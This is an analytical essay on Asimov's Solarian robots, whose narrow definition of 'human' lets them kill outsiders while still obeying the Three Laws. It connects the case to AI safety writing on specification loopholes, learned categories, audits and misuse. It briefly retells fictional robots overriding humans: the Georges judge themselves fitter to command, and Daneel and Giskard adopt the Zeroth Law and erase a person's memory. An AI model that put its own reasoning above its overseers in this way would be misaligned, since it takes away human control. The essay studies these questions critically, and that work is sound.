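# Asimov's Solarian Robots: How a Narrow Definition of "Human" Defeats the Three Laws

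## The Three Laws and the robots of Solaria

Solaria is a fictional planet in the novels of the American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Its people build robots that obey the Three Laws of Robotics, the rules Asimov devised to keep robots from harming humans. The robots still attack human visitors, because their makers have defined "human" to include only Solarians. This happens in two late novels, *Robots and Empire* (1985) and *Foundation and Earth* (1986).

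### The Three Laws

Asimov began writing robot stories around 1940, when he had grown tired of plots in which a robot turns on its creator. He wanted machines that engineers had designed with safeguards, like any other tool. He credited the wording of those safeguards to John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Astounding*, and to a conversation in December 1940, though Campbell thought the rules were already implicit in Asimov's stories. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, the First Law appeared on its own in the story "Liar!" in May 1941, and the full set followed in "Runaround" in March 1942. In order of priority, the Laws are:

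1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.
2. A robot must obey orders from human beings, unless an order would conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, so long as doing so does not conflict with the First or Second Law.

The exception clauses rank the Three Laws. A robot will walk into a furnace on command, because obedience outranks survival, but it will refuse a command to push a human in. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) explains the consequences for readers who work in computing. Under the First Law, a robot cannot serve as a weapon or an accomplice, and it must abandon a task already under way if continuing would injure someone. It also cannot defend itself if doing so would hurt a human. The clause about inaction adds a duty to rescue humans from harm.

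In the stories, the Laws are ranked less rigidly than their wording suggests. Asimov treated them as pressures of varying strength inside the robot's brain that can balance each other. The robot in "Runaround" has an unusually strong Third Law and a weak order to approach something dangerous, so it circles the danger at the distance where the two pressures cancel out. Clarke notes that the later novels call it "roblock" when a robot freezes between two roughly equal and contradictory orders. On Solaria, most of the characters accept an explanation for their own survival that relies on this idea.

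The other premise of the fiction is that nobody can leave the Laws out, because they are part of the architecture of the "positronic brain", the invented device that every Asimov robot thinks with. In *The Caves of Steel* (1954), the detective Elijah Baley asks a roboticist, Dr. Gerrigel, why someone could not simply build a robot without the First Law. The LessWrong post *asimov on building robots without the first law* (2023) reproduces the exchange. Gerrigel replies that even a slightly new type of brain occupies the research staff of a fair-sized factory for up to a year, and that the staff can manage it that quickly only because they start from a standard theory whose assumptions include the Three Laws. He says a theory without them would need about fifty years of work before it yielded robots comparable to the modern ones. Baley finds it hard to believe that nobody has done that work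 in several thousand years, and Gerrigel answers that nobody would care to do it.

Asimov did not always treat the Three Laws as fixed. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a few robots have only half of the First Law, which forbids them to harm a human but gives them no duty to prevent harm. Their makers wanted robots that would stop "rescuing" people from harmless doses of radiation. By the period of the Solaria novels, building a robot without the Laws is no longer practical, but designers can still define the words in them. The First Law protects "a human being" without saying what one is, so the people who build the robot's brain can supply the definition. The fan-written site TV Tropes describes the Solarian method as a way around a rule that the robots' makers could not remove.

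### The overseer in *Robots and Empire*

The plot of *Robots and Empire* depends on a rivalry between two branches of humanity. Spacers descend from the first emigrants from Earth. They occupy fifty planets, live up to four centuries and leave most work to robots. Settlers come from a second, much later wave of emigration. They have ordinary lifespans, mostly shun robots and revere Earth as their mother-world. Both groups are fully human, and so are the Solarians in this novel.

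Asimov introduced Solaria, the last Spacer world to be founded, in *The Naked Sun* (1957). Each Solarian lives on an enormous estate among thousands of robots and can hardly bear the physical presence of other people. Baley travels there to investigate the murder of a scientist, Rikaine Delmarre. He works out that the First Law stops a robot only from doing what it knows to be harmful, so a robot will poison someone's food if it does not know that the substance is poison. Delmarre's widow, Gladia, later leaves Solaria for Aurora, another Spacer planet.

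*Robots and Empire* opens about two centuries later. Gladia is still alive, and Solaria appears to be empty. Its people have disappeared within a couple of months without telling the other Spacers where they were going or why, leaving behind a vast number of robots. Settler traders see the robots as free merchandise, since other Spacers would pay well for them. According to the fan-written Asimov Wiki entry on the novel, two Settler ships land to collect some of the robots, and both are destroyed within hours.

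A third captain, D.G. Baley, a descendant of the detective, decides to try. He asks Gladia to come with him because he hopes a native of the planet will have some influence over its robots. She is the only Solarian anyone can find, although her knowledge of the planet is two hundred years out of date. She brings two robots from her household, Daneel and Giskard. Daneel is humaniform, meaning that he looks human. Giskard does not look human, but he can read and adjust minds, a secret he shares only with Daneel.

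They land on Gladia's former estate. The robots there cannot say where their masters have gone, and none of them knows her. When D.G. tries to question the estate's overseer, Landaree, who seems to be a woman, she attacks him at once. Landaree is a humaniform robot with instructions to destroy intruders, and she accepts Gladia as human but not D.G. or Daneel. Gladia gains a little time by shouting orders at her. Daneel grapples with her and holds her off briefly, but begins to lose. Landaree then stops functioning, just as D.G. is about to die.

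Before they leave, the travellers take a nuclear intensifier from two other robots on the estate. The device forces a fusion reactor to overload and explode, and it was meant for the travellers' ship. Presumably the two earlier ships were destroyed in the same way.

Back on board, nobody can understand how a robot with the First Law in its brain could try to kill a man. Daneel explains that Landaree had a modified definition of a human being. She treated anyone with a Solarian accent as human and everyone else as nonhuman. Gladia still sounded Solarian enough to pass after two hundred years on Aurora, but D.G., a human from a Settler world, did not. Landaree was right that Daneel is not human, but she based that on his speech, not on his being a robot.

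D.G. finds the idea disturbing and sees that it would endanger the Solarians too, since a robot might immediately attack one who mispronounced a word. The party reasons that nobody would live among such machines, and takes this as a sign that the Solarians really are gone. The inference is sensible, given that no Solarian is in view, but *Foundation and Earth* later reveals that the Solarians survived and still keep robots with an equally exclusive definition of "human."

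The definition excludes other Spacers as well as Settlers. Later in the novel, news arrives that an Auroran ship has also been destroyed on Solaria, although Aurorans are Spacers who share the Solarians' long lives and dependence on robots. On Daneel's account, Landaree obeyed all three Laws, and the First did not apply to D.G. because, by her definition, he was not a human being. Harper Voyager's page for *Robots and Empire* instead describes the robots as killing "in defiance of the Three Laws of Robotics", which is how it looks to the Settlers at first.

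It is less certain how Landaree would have treated Gladia if Gladia had stood directly in her way. Asimov Wiki's entry on Landaree describes her as prepared to harm Gladia to reach her targets. Its entry on the novel makes a weaker claim, that Gladia's humanity was not enough to override the instructions about intruders. A robot that ignores one human's order because another human's order carries more weight is still following the Second Law, but a robot that would injure a person it knows to be human is breaking the First, and the accent test could not explain that. The weaker claim fits better with the rest of the episode, since Daneel's explanation assumes that the robot's Laws were working normally.

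Daneel tells the humans that Landaree stopped because her standing instructions conflicted with Gladia's commands, and the contradiction ruined her brain, a failure called roblock. This is plausible within the fiction. Both sets of orders came from people she counted as human, and if destroying D.G. harmed no human being, the First Law could not settle the conflict. Gladia has doubts, but nobody can think of a better explanation. In fact, Giskard had arrived just in time and shut Landaree down with his mental powers, which Daneel's explanation keeps secret. D.G. was therefore saved by an ability that ordinary robots lack, not by the Laws or a flaw in the definition.

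The incident influences Daneel and Giskard's later reasoning about the Laws, which leads them to the Zeroth Law, a rule that puts humanity as a whole above any single person. According to TV Tropes, Kelden Amadiro, the Auroran roboticist plotting to destroy Earth, tries to argue that Earth's inhabitants are not human either, and is told that Solaria is a bad precedent.

### The altered Solarians of *Foundation and Earth*

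*Foundation and Earth* takes place many thousands of years afterwards, when most people in the galaxy have forgotten robots and the location of Earth. Three travellers are looking for Earth: Golan Trevize, a politician; Janov Pelorat, a historian; and Bliss, a woman from the planet Gaia, whose inhabitants share a collective mind. Their search takes them to Solaria, where they find people living.

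There are fewer than two thousand Solarians. They have engineered themselves into hermaphrodites who can each produce a child without a partner. They have also added an organ to the brain that lets them channel, or "transduce", large flows of energy, so a single Solarian can power and control all the robots on an estate. They have long disliked company and now meet one another only as images. They have children only to replace the dead.

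The penalty for landing on Solaria is death. Sarton Bander, the Solarian whose estate the travellers have reached, tries to carry it out in person, using the transducing organ as a weapon. Bliss, who can act on minds and on the energies they handle, deflects the attack as Bander makes it and unintentionally kills Bander. No robot takes part in the attack. Solarians are willing to kill outsiders themselves, and their robots are one more means of doing so.

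While looking for a way out from deep in Bander's underground mansion, the travellers find Bander's young child, Fallom, who helps them reach the surface. They take Fallom with them when they leave the planet. If Fallom had stayed, the Solarians would have killed the child. Fallom is too young to take over Bander's estate, so an older child from another estate would do so, leaving Fallom surplus to a population that the Solarians keep fixed.

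Asimov returns to the definition in this part of the book. The Solarians' guardian robots, a planetary police force of unspecified size, recognise only Solarians as human. The First Law therefore gives a visitor no more protection from a guardian than D.G. had from Landaree. D.G. and the Solarians of his day belonged to one species, and Landaree could tell them apart only by their accents. The Solarians whom the guardians serve now differ from the rest of humanity in body and brain, but Bander's visitors are still human by any definition a reader of the novel would use.

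### What the two novels leave open

Asimov shows the narrow definition in only two kinds of robot, the overseer in the first book and the guardians in the second, and does not say that every robot on Solaria has it. In *Robots and Empire* the lower-ranking robots depend on their overseer to tell them whether a creature is human. An ordinary field robot may therefore have the usual definition and simply rely on its overseer's judgment, in which case altering one brain would be enough to turn a whole estate's robots against a visitor. The two robots with the nuclear intensifier could have been acting on Landaree's instructions or on a narrow definition of their own.

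Daneel infers the accent test from whom Landaree attacked and whom she spared, and the Solarian designers who could have confirmed it have already left. His account fits what happened, and no one in the party offers another explanation. But Gladia is the only Solarian Landaree meets in the story, so D.G.'s fear that a slip of the tongue could get a Solarian killed remains a guess about how strict the test was. The danger to Fallom is not evidence about the guardians either, because it comes from the customs of adult Solarians, who would kill a surplus child whatever their robots took that child to be.

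## How a narrow definition defeats the First Law

The first clause of the First Law is a universal rule: for every x, if H(x), do not injure x, where H(x) means "x is human". A robot has no direct access to H(x). It has to judge from what it sees and hears, using a working definition, D(x). The rule it follows in practice is therefore "for every x, if D(x), do not injure x".

The two rules agree as long as D and H apply to the same beings. Some things may satisfy D without being human, such as a machine that passes for a person, and the robot will then protect and obey them unnecessarily. The robot's rule doesn't protect humans who fail to satisfy D, because its "if" clause is false for them. The robot can kill such a person while fully obeying the only version of the First Law in its brain.

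In a passage from *Robots and Empire* that Clarke quotes, Daneel and Giskard conclude that the Laws "might be whatever those who design robots define them to be". A designer could pick criteria other than accent, and Clarke mentions skin colour and a range of heights.

### The other clauses

The words "human being" also appear in the Second Law, and the Third depends on the first two, so changing the definition affects all three. A Solarian robot does not have to obey an outsider, so D.G. could not have called Landaree off even if no Solarian had ever told her to attack. It does have to obey a Solarian's order to kill an outsider. An ordinary robot must refuse such an order because it conflicts with the First Law, but under the Solarian definition there is no conflict, so refusing would violate the Second Law.

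The ban on hurting humans in self-defence also covers only those who meet the narrow definition, so a robot using that definition can kill an attacker who doesn't.

The First Law's clause about inaction has the worst consequences. Suppose a robot judges that a visitor is about to hurt a Solarian. The clause requires it to step in. Under the usual definition of "human", the robot would also have to weigh the injury to the visitor, but under the narrow definition that injury doesn't count, so attacking the visitor becomes a duty. If an attack were the only way to prevent the harm, even the Solarian could not call it off, because the Second Law, which requires obedience, ranks below the First.

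Asimov does not show this happening. No Solarian is present for Landaree to rescue, and Asimov Wiki attributes her attack to instructions to destroy intruders, which makes it a matter of the Second Law. The Solarians needed that order as well as the narrow definition, because the definition only removes a prohibition. A robot that had the definition, but had no orders about visitors and saw no threat in them, would have no reason to attack D.G.

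### The accent test, case by case

Landaree's test gives the following results when applied to the characters she meets and to two cases that the novel leaves out.

| Who | Human? | Passes the accent test? | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladia | Yes | Yes | Landaree accepts her as human | Event in the novel |
| D.G. Baley | Yes | No | Landaree attacks him | Event in the novel |
| Daneel | No | No | Landaree does not count him as human, and fights him | Event in the novel |
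| An outsider who imitates the accent | Yes | Yes, if the imitation is good | Landaree would protect and obey the outsider | Inference |
| Landaree herself | No | Probably | She would count as human by her own test | Inference |

Asimov Wiki's *R. Landaree* describes the requirement as an authentic Solarian accent. But a robot can check only sounds, and a skilled mimic makes the same sounds as a native. If the travellers had known about the test beforehand, learning to imitate the accent might have protected D.G. better than carrying a weapon.

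The last row is puzzling because Landaree's makers built her to pass for a Solarian woman, so she presumably speaks like one. If accent were the entire test, the First Law would require her to protect herself as a human, and she would have to obey any robot on the estate with a Solarian accent. Nothing in the episode suggests that she works this way. Her definition probably has a further condition, such as "and is not a robot I know of", which Daneel's short explanation omits.

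The table also combines two separate faults. The first is that the Solarian designers deliberately limited the Laws to Solarians, which is why D.G. nearly dies. The second is that Landaree identifies Solarians by their accent, a proxy that is easy to hear and usually reliable but can give the wrong answer even by the designers' own standards. She would accept the mimic and reject a Solarian with a speech impediment or a baby who cannot yet talk. D.G.'s worry about a mispronounced word concerns this second fault. Gladia's case could be another example of it, since nobody knows whether the designers wanted their robots to accept a woman who had emigrated two centuries earlier.

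Better engineering helps with only one of these faults. A more accurate test for Solarians would protect the baby and detect the mimic, but it would also exclude D.G. more reliably. By *Foundation and Earth*, Solarians have a brain organ that no other humans have, so a robot able to detect it could almost always tell Solarians from other people. Asimov does not say what test the novel's guardian robots use. If it is similar, their masters are safe from them, but visitors are in more danger than D.G. was.

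Berens, in *Retro futures and who counts as human* (2025), similarly distinguishes accident from intent. He compares Solaria to a face-detection program that failed to detect the dark-skinned face of the researcher Joy Buolamwini until she put on a white mask. He writes that people usually treat such a failure as a lapse in accuracy, and that the novel frightens him because someone could produce the same result out of malice. In his retelling, the robots stop attacking once they hear Gladia's accent, which would mean her accent protects the whole party. In Asimov Wiki's summary, Landaree accepts Gladia but keeps attacking her companions, as we should expect if the robots apply their definition of "human" to each person separately.

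### Asimov's other ways round the Laws

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that many of Asimov's plots grow out of quibbles over what "human" means or out of altered versions of the Laws. The stories closest to Solaria differ in what changes (the Law, the robot's beliefs about the facts, or the definition of "human") and in who changes it.

| Story | What changes | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
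| "Little Lost Robot" (1947) | The rule | The robots' makers |
| *The Naked Sun* (1957) | The facts as the robot knows them | Whoever builds or instructs the robot |
| "Reason" (1941) | The facts as the robot knows them | The robot |
| *Lucky Starr and the Rings of Saturn* (1958) | The facts about one man, or arguably the definition | The robot's master |
| The two Solaria novels | The definition | The robots' makers |
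| "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) | The definition | The robots |

In "Little Lost Robot" the makers delete the First Law's clause about inaction but don't change the definition of "human". Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, explains how a robot modified this way could kill someone. It might drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. The deletion weakens everyone's protection equally, whereas the Solarian definition leaves some people fully protected and the rest with no protection. The deletion is also easier to detect, because anyone who reads the modified First Law can see that half of it is missing, while Landaree's First Law has the same wording as Daneel's.

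In *The Naked Sun*, robots can be made to harm people without changing the First Law or the definition of "human", because they don't know what their actions will do, as in Elijah Baley's example of the poisoned food. Baley thinks an honest First Law would include the words "to its knowledge". According to *Isaac Asimov's Future History* (2012), a critical survey of the series, roboticists omit those words to hide the fact that robots can serve as weapons. Baley sees that a murderer could split the job among several robots so that none of them recognises what its own part will do. He also imagines a warship with a positronic brain, no crew and no life support. Such a ship would assume that other ships were crewless too, so the First Law would not stop it from firing on them. Its masters could also have it bombard a planet by telling it that only robots lived there.

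The warship would stop if someone convinced it that there were people aboard its target. Landaree could see and hear D.G. at close range, and he looked, moved and talked like a man, but this did not convince her that he was human. Whatever her makers put into her brain worked as a criterion for judging evidence, not as a belief that evidence could overturn. This distinguishes her from a robot whose makers simply told it something false about who is human, though the two would be hard to tell apart if evidence could change her definition.

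A robot can also get the facts wrong on its own. The robot in "Reason" runs a solar power station and refuses to believe that the planets receiving its energy beams, or their inhabitants, exist. Its supervisors fear that it will let a beam stray and burn a populated area.

*Lucky Starr and the Rings of Saturn*, a book Asimov wrote for younger readers under the name Paul French, has a case between giving a robot false facts and giving it a false definition. The people of Sirius have bred themselves to be tall and alike. One of them persuades his robot that Bigman, a very short visitor, is not human, and the robot almost kills him. The master lies about only one individual, but the lie works because every human the robot has known was tall, so its idea of "human" had probably narrowed before anyone set out to exploit it. A persuasive owner can therefore get a robot to exclude people from its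 definition of "human" just by talking to it, without building the narrow definition into its brain at the factory as the Solarians did.

In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him", the company U.S. Robots wants the opposite of a narrow definition, but its plan also fails. It hopes to sell robots on Earth, where they would have to obey orders from children, fools and criminals, so it designs a series nicknamed George to learn whose orders deserve obedience. The Georges learn to disregard shape and to prefer people who are fit "by mind, character, and knowledge" (Clarke quotes the phrase from the story). Two of them apply these criteria to themselves. They are rational, principled and well informed, and they differ from other candidates only in body, which they have learned to ignore, so they conclude that they are human and fitter to command than anyone else.

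At this step, the Georges widen "human" to include robots without excluding anyone. They then rank the people within the definition, and the ranking threatens everyone else. *Isaac Asimov's Future History* observes that the sensible instruction to look past superficial differences leads them to treat the difference between flesh and metal as superficial too. Checking that every human being satisfies a robot's definition would expose the flaw in Landaree's definition but not in the Georges'.

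### A planted loophole

A specification loophole is a gap between a rule's wording and its purpose that lets a system satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose. TV Tropes fairly lists the Solarian method under "Loophole Abuse", but the Solarians are the ones abusing the loophole. They planted it, and Landaree did what they built her to do, without searching her Laws for a way to kill people. The wording closely fits the Solarians' purpose, so the gap appears only in relation to what everybody else took the First Law to be for.

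In specification gaming, an AI system itself finds and exploits such a gap. Calvin's falling weight would be an example if a robot ever tried it, since the makers who cut the clause wanted only to stop needless rescues. The Georges come close, because following their instructions leads them to a conclusion that their makers never foresaw and would have dreaded. But Asimov presents them as reasoning sincerely rather than looking for an excuse.

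The difference affects who is likely to fix the problem. A maker who discovers that a robot is exploiting loopholes in its rules has good reason to repair them, but the Solarians had none, and any test they ran on Landaree would have shown her working as intended. Only an outsider would have reported a fault, and the crews of the first two Settler ships died before they could.

### The robots' own answer

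Daneel and Giskard see the Solarian definition as a threat to everyone, including Solarians. They reason that if different makers give their robots different narrow definitions, "there can only be measureless destruction", because each group's robots would be free to kill everyone outside that group. They instead define human beings as all members of the species *Homo sapiens*.

This restores D.G.'s protection and removes any role for accent or planet of birth. A robot still needs a working definition, because it can see neither species nor humanity directly. In practice it will go largely by appearance, and Clarke points to a scene in the same novel in which a humaniform robot looks human enough to confuse an ordinary robot and slow its reactions. Daneel does not keep strictly to the definition. When an assassin fires at a stage where Gladia is speaking, Daneel moves to shield Giskard because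 he has worked out that Giskard is the more likely target. Giskard objects that the First Law required Daneel to protect Gladia if there was any chance the shot was meant for her. Daneel replies that he regards Giskard as more than just a robot.

The Solarian case also leads the two robots towards more dangerous doubts about the Laws themselves. Daneel begins to say that if the Laws are not absolute and human beings can modify them, then perhaps robots might do so too under the right conditions. Giskard begs him to go no further, and Daneel, with a hum in his voice, cannot finish the sentence. On another occasion one of them says that the First Law is not enough, and both fall silent.

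The step is logically weak, because engineers' ability to alter a brain while building it does not show that the brain can alter itself by thinking. But once Daneel sees that the content of the First Law depends on someone's choice, he can no longer treat it as a fact of nature, and he begins to ask what the Law is for. He completes the thought later in the novel, while the roboticist Vasilia is threatening to destroy him and take Giskard away. Drawing on old conversations with Elijah Baley, he states the Zeroth Law, which forbids a robot to injure humanity as a whole or to let it come to harm by failing to act. Giskard finds it too abstract to accept fully, but he accepts enough of it to stop Vasilia and erase part of her memory.

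The species definition determines who counts as human, while the Zeroth Law allows a robot to harm a human if humanity as a whole will benefit. The Zeroth Law also depends on the word "humanity", which is vaguer than "human", the word the Solarians exploited. In *Foundation and Earth*, Daneel admits that he could never decide in practice what would injure humanity, because a human being is a concrete object and humanity is an abstraction. Giskard had died thousands of years earlier, after letting a plot to make Earth slowly radioactive go ahead. He believed it would push people out to settle the galaxy, but his uncertainty about the outcome destroyed his brain.

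The species definition is hard to apply to the altered Solarians. Biologists often define a species as a group of organisms that can breed with one another, but each Solarian reproduces alone. Solarians are human by ancestry but perhaps not by anatomy, and the definition does not specify which a robot should use. A robot that used anatomy would not have to protect Bander's child, Fallom, so a rule adopted to protect other people from the Solarians' robots would leave Solarians unprotected from everyone else's robots. Asimov leaves their status in doubt. At the end of *Foundation and Earth*, Trevize argues that humanity must unite against possible invaders from outside the galaxy, and adds that there should be time, provided the enemy is not already among them. As he says this, he notices Fallom watching him and feels uneasy.

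## How AI safety writers use the example

Roger Clarke's paper on the Three Laws appeared in two parts in the magazine *IEEE Computer*, in December 1993 and January 1994. Clarke treats Asimov's fiction as a thought experiment. Asimov wanted rules that would reliably control semi-autonomous machines, and Clarke asks whether real engineers could have such rules. His discussion of the word "human" draws on *Robots and Empire*, though he never names Solaria.

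### Clarke on descriptions and audits

A robot has to tell humans from robots before any of the Laws can apply. Its makers can therefore manipulate its behaviour by choosing how it recognises humans, such as by accent or, in Clarke's other examples, by skin colour or height. Clarke also thinks the boundary between humans and robots might shift without manipulation. People already have pacemakers and artificial limbs, and he expects more replacement parts to follow, while robots are gaining more human abilities. A robot that told people from machines by what they were made of might one day mistake a patient with artificial parts for a machine.

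A novelist can declare that every robot's brain contains the Laws, but engineers would have to show it, so Clarke calls for audits. Engineers would need to know how to prevent, detect and deal with bad programming, deliberate or accidental, including hidden entry points and malicious code disguised as something harmless. Clarke also wants a second layer of controls to check the first, and legal responsibility for harm settled in advance. He is not confident that audits would succeed, because he thinks nobody can devise effective compliance tests for complex systems that face hostile opponents, as military systems do.

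Landaree's First Law was present and working, so to find the flaw an auditor would have had to examine her definition of "human", or bring her people from several planets and see whom she protected. An auditor might not be able to read such a definition in a real machine. Clarke expects most of a machine's values to be implicit and scattered across the system, with no single module that someone could inspect and replace.

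He also drafts a longer set of Laws. One addition forbids a robot to act unless its actions are subject to the Laws, and another forbids it to help make a robot whose actions are not. Neither would have helped D.G., because Landaree's actions were subject to the Laws as her makers defined their terms.

Clarke concludes that Asimov's stories, taken together, disprove the idea Asimov began with, that a set of rules can reliably constrain robots. The definition of "human" is one of his reasons, along with deadlock between orders, the judgment a robot needs to weigh one harm against another, and the difficulty of updating old machines.

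### Who names Solaria

Few writers on AI mention Solaria, and fewer mention it for its definition of "human". Berens does so in the column that compares the accent test to biased face detection, but his subject is algorithmic bias, and he does not develop an argument about safety rules. You On AI Encyclopedia's *Solaria* uses the planet of *The Naked Sun* as the extreme case of a society dependent on automation. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) comes closer, citing *The Naked Sun* for the way groups with different ethics manipulate the Laws. In that novel, though, people manipulate the Laws by controlling what the robots know, and the narrow definition first appears in *Robots and Empire*.

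### Critics of "harm" and critics of "human"

Most critics of the Three Laws don't mention Solaria, and they usually focus on the word "harm". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) is typical. It asks whether a home robot should stop its owner from going out into traffic, and whether a robot may give a medicine that has side effects. Its response to proponents of the Laws doesn't discuss who counts as human.

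The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran the best-known campaign against the Laws, timed for the July 2004 release of the film *I, Robot*. *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), an early call for volunteers, presents the project as a continuation of Asimov's own habit of taking the Laws apart. *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (Emerson, 2004) calls the constraints shown in the film "extremely dangerous" but does not discuss how to define either word.

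The definitions did come up in a mailing-list discussion of the campaign. One correspondent worried that an AI might become so intelligent that it no longer considered itself a robot, and so exempt itself from laws about robots. Tymes (2004), in *"3 Laws Unsafe" by the Singularity Institute*, replied that the rule could say "this unit" instead of "a robot", but conceded that his version still held only "modulo definitions of 'harm' and 'human being'". The same fix doesn't work for "human being", because a machine can refer to itself without a description but needs one to pick out humans.

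Most of Bostrom's questions about the Laws in *Superintelligence* (2014) concern harm, such as how to weigh a large risk to a few people against a small risk to many. He also asks how we define "human being", and why the Laws ignore animals and digital minds that might matter morally. The last question would remain even if a robot recognised every human perfectly.

In a Gizmodo article, George Dvorsky writes that the Laws fail to define "humans" and "robots" or to distinguish them properly. He interviewed two AI theorists, Ben Goertzel and Louie Helm. Goertzel comes closest to the Solarian problem when he says the terms are ambiguous and their meaning depends on the mind interpreting them. Helm objects to the whole approach. He calls the Laws adversarial and says rule-based ethics is a broken foundation.

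Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, covered the subject in *Why Asimov's Laws of Robotics Don't Work* (Miles, 2015), an episode of the YouTube series Computerphile. According to a student's summary in a comment under the class blog post *A Deconstruction of the 3 Laws of Robotics* (2017), Miles argues that people understand "human" and "harm" by association, that a robot starts without those associations, and that programmers would have to settle our moral disputes before they could write the code.

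### How a machine could learn a narrow definition

These critics all imagine someone writing a definition, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, considers a machine that learns its categories from examples. In *Magical Categories* (2008), he attacks a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then base a more intelligent system's values on that recognition. Yudkowsky warns that such a system might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any person and would not make such a silly mistake.

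Yudkowsky replies that a machine's skill at recognition does not determine which category it has learned. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2^65,536 possible images. A concept classifies each image as a member or a non-member, so there are 2^N possible concepts. Each labelled training image rules out half of the remaining concepts, so n different images leave 2^(N−n), which is still unimaginably large for any n that a person could collect. The machine's built-in tendencies in generalising determine which of the remaining concepts it adopts.

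He illustrates this with a story that he says may not be true. Army researchers train a network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it passes their tests, but all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather. The same thing could happen on Solaria without any plot against outsiders. If a robot learned "human" on an estate where everyone had a Solarian accent, its lessons would fit "human with a Solarian accent" equally well, and the difference would not show until a visitor without the accent arrived.

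Yudkowsky comes closest to discussing the definition of "human" with the case of Terri Schiavo, though it is not his main example. Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over her life support. He argues that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support would be murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was ever in that condition. The people who labelled the pictures had not decided how to classify such a case either.

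The counting argument shows that examples alone cannot determine a category. A real learning system may still learn a good one, since most of the other concepts that fit the examples are too irregular for any practical system to learn. The main risk is that it learns a simple concept, like cloudy weather or an accent, that happens to match the intended one throughout the training data.

### The argument in premises

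Put together, the points about definitions and learning make an argument that nobody in this literature states in full using Solaria:

1. A rule protects only those whom its terms pick out.
2. Something outside the rule fixes whom the terms pick out.
3. Whoever fixes the terms may have a motive to narrow them, or a learning process may narrow them by accident.
4. Therefore, a machine's obedience to the rule does not prove that people are safe from it.

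The first premise is a matter of logic, and Roman slavery illustrates it. In the Less Wrong thread *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, one commenter argues that ancient Romans writing a list of constraints for an AI would not have included a ban on slavery, because they practised it. According to another comment, Roman law did forbid enslaving the free-born. A Roman AI could have enforced that law perfectly while helping to run a slave market.

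Robots would still need a working definition of "human" even if the rule included one, as Daneel and Giskard propose with *Homo sapiens*. That working definition depends on a machine's design or training, so writing a definition into the rule may not be enough to reject the second premise.

Clarke offers a more ordinary motive for the third premise than the Solarians' hostility. He observes that the Laws favour no class of humans, not even a robot's owner, whereas people usually assume that a computer system exists mainly to benefit its owner. In this respect, the Solarian robots resemble commercial technology more than Asimov's other robots do. Clarke proposes giving other affected people a say in the design, for example through independent impact statements that the public can debate before a large project goes ahead.

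Watching a robot obey its makers cannot show whether its working definition of "human" includes every human.

### A tighter definition

One natural response is that the Laws failed because Asimov left them vague, so engineers should define the terms exactly. *Vindicating the Three Laws of Robotics*, a 2025 preprint, attempts this. It attributes all the Laws' problems to vague language and promises a formal version with no loopholes for bad actors to exploit.

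Its treatment of harm is detailed. For each action *a* and each human *h*, the robot estimates the rate at which the action would damage that person, physically or psychologically, at each moment *t*. It adds up the damage until a time limit *T*, giving later damage less weight:

d(a, h) = E[ ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) r(t) dt ]

Here *r(t)* is the rate of damage to *h*, λ sets how quickly the weight falls, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The revised First Law requires the robot to keep *d(a, h)* below a threshold *X* for every human who has not validly consented to the risk. If it cannot, it must minimize the worst damage to any one person and use total damage to break ties.

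The preprint defines humans in one line, where *H* is "the set of identifiable humans", and does not explain what makes someone human or who decides. It leaves the harm threshold, the time limit and the exact ordering to the legal authorities of each jurisdiction, and presents the resulting variation as a way to respect different cultures.

Suppose a Solarian engineer installs these formulas and lets *H* contain only Solarians. When Landaree considers attacking D.G., she calculates the damage to Gladia but not to him. Psychological damage counts, so his life would depend on whether Gladia's distress at seeing him killed exceeded *X*. He could not order Landaree to stop, since the revised Second Law covers only requests from members of *H*. The preprint also recommends its version as auditable, but an auditor using the Solarians' *H* would find that Landaree had complied.

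*Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a blogger's commentary on Bostrom's book, gives the usual reply to calls for tighter wording. A robot told to prevent harm might put everyone into an artificial coma. Adding a clause to forbid that would still leave other vague terms, and drafters of human laws have never foreseen every case. Bostrom makes the same point by quoting Bertrand Russell's remark that you don't realize how vague everything is until you try to make it precise. Helm, asked whether a few changes could rescue the Laws, says that no patch exists.

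This reply works better for "harm" than for Solaria's definition of "human." Landaree's definition was precise, since an accent is easier to check than species membership, but it was still wrong. Precision would help if the robots' makers had to publish the definition, because a Settler could then read it before landing.

### Misuse by the makers

Another view is that the Solaria example isn't relevant to alignment, which usually means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. Landaree did what her developers intended, so on this view the episode is an example of misuse.

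*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) lists three assumptions behind the Laws: programmers are willing to build them in, programmers are able to, and the AI cannot get beyond them by itself. If all three held, the remaining task would be to find suitable principles. The Solarians were clearly able to build in the Laws, and Landaree showed no sign of escaping them. The disagreement is over whether her makers were willing, which depends on whether "the Laws" means Asimov's words or the protection everyone else understood them to provide.

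The objection classifies the case correctly but does not refute the argument, because the third premise allows for accident as well as motive. The robot that learned the meaning of "human" from Solarian accents alone would be an alignment failure, since its makers never meant it to attack visitors. Either robot would put D.G. in the same danger, and he could not tell from its behaviour which kind he had met.

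Wider testing may be enough for makers who narrowed the definition by accident. But makers like the Solarians have no reason to repair it, so someone else needs the power to inspect their machines. Clarke's proposals on audits and legal responsibility would do more against the Solarians than any advance in training methods.

### A plot device

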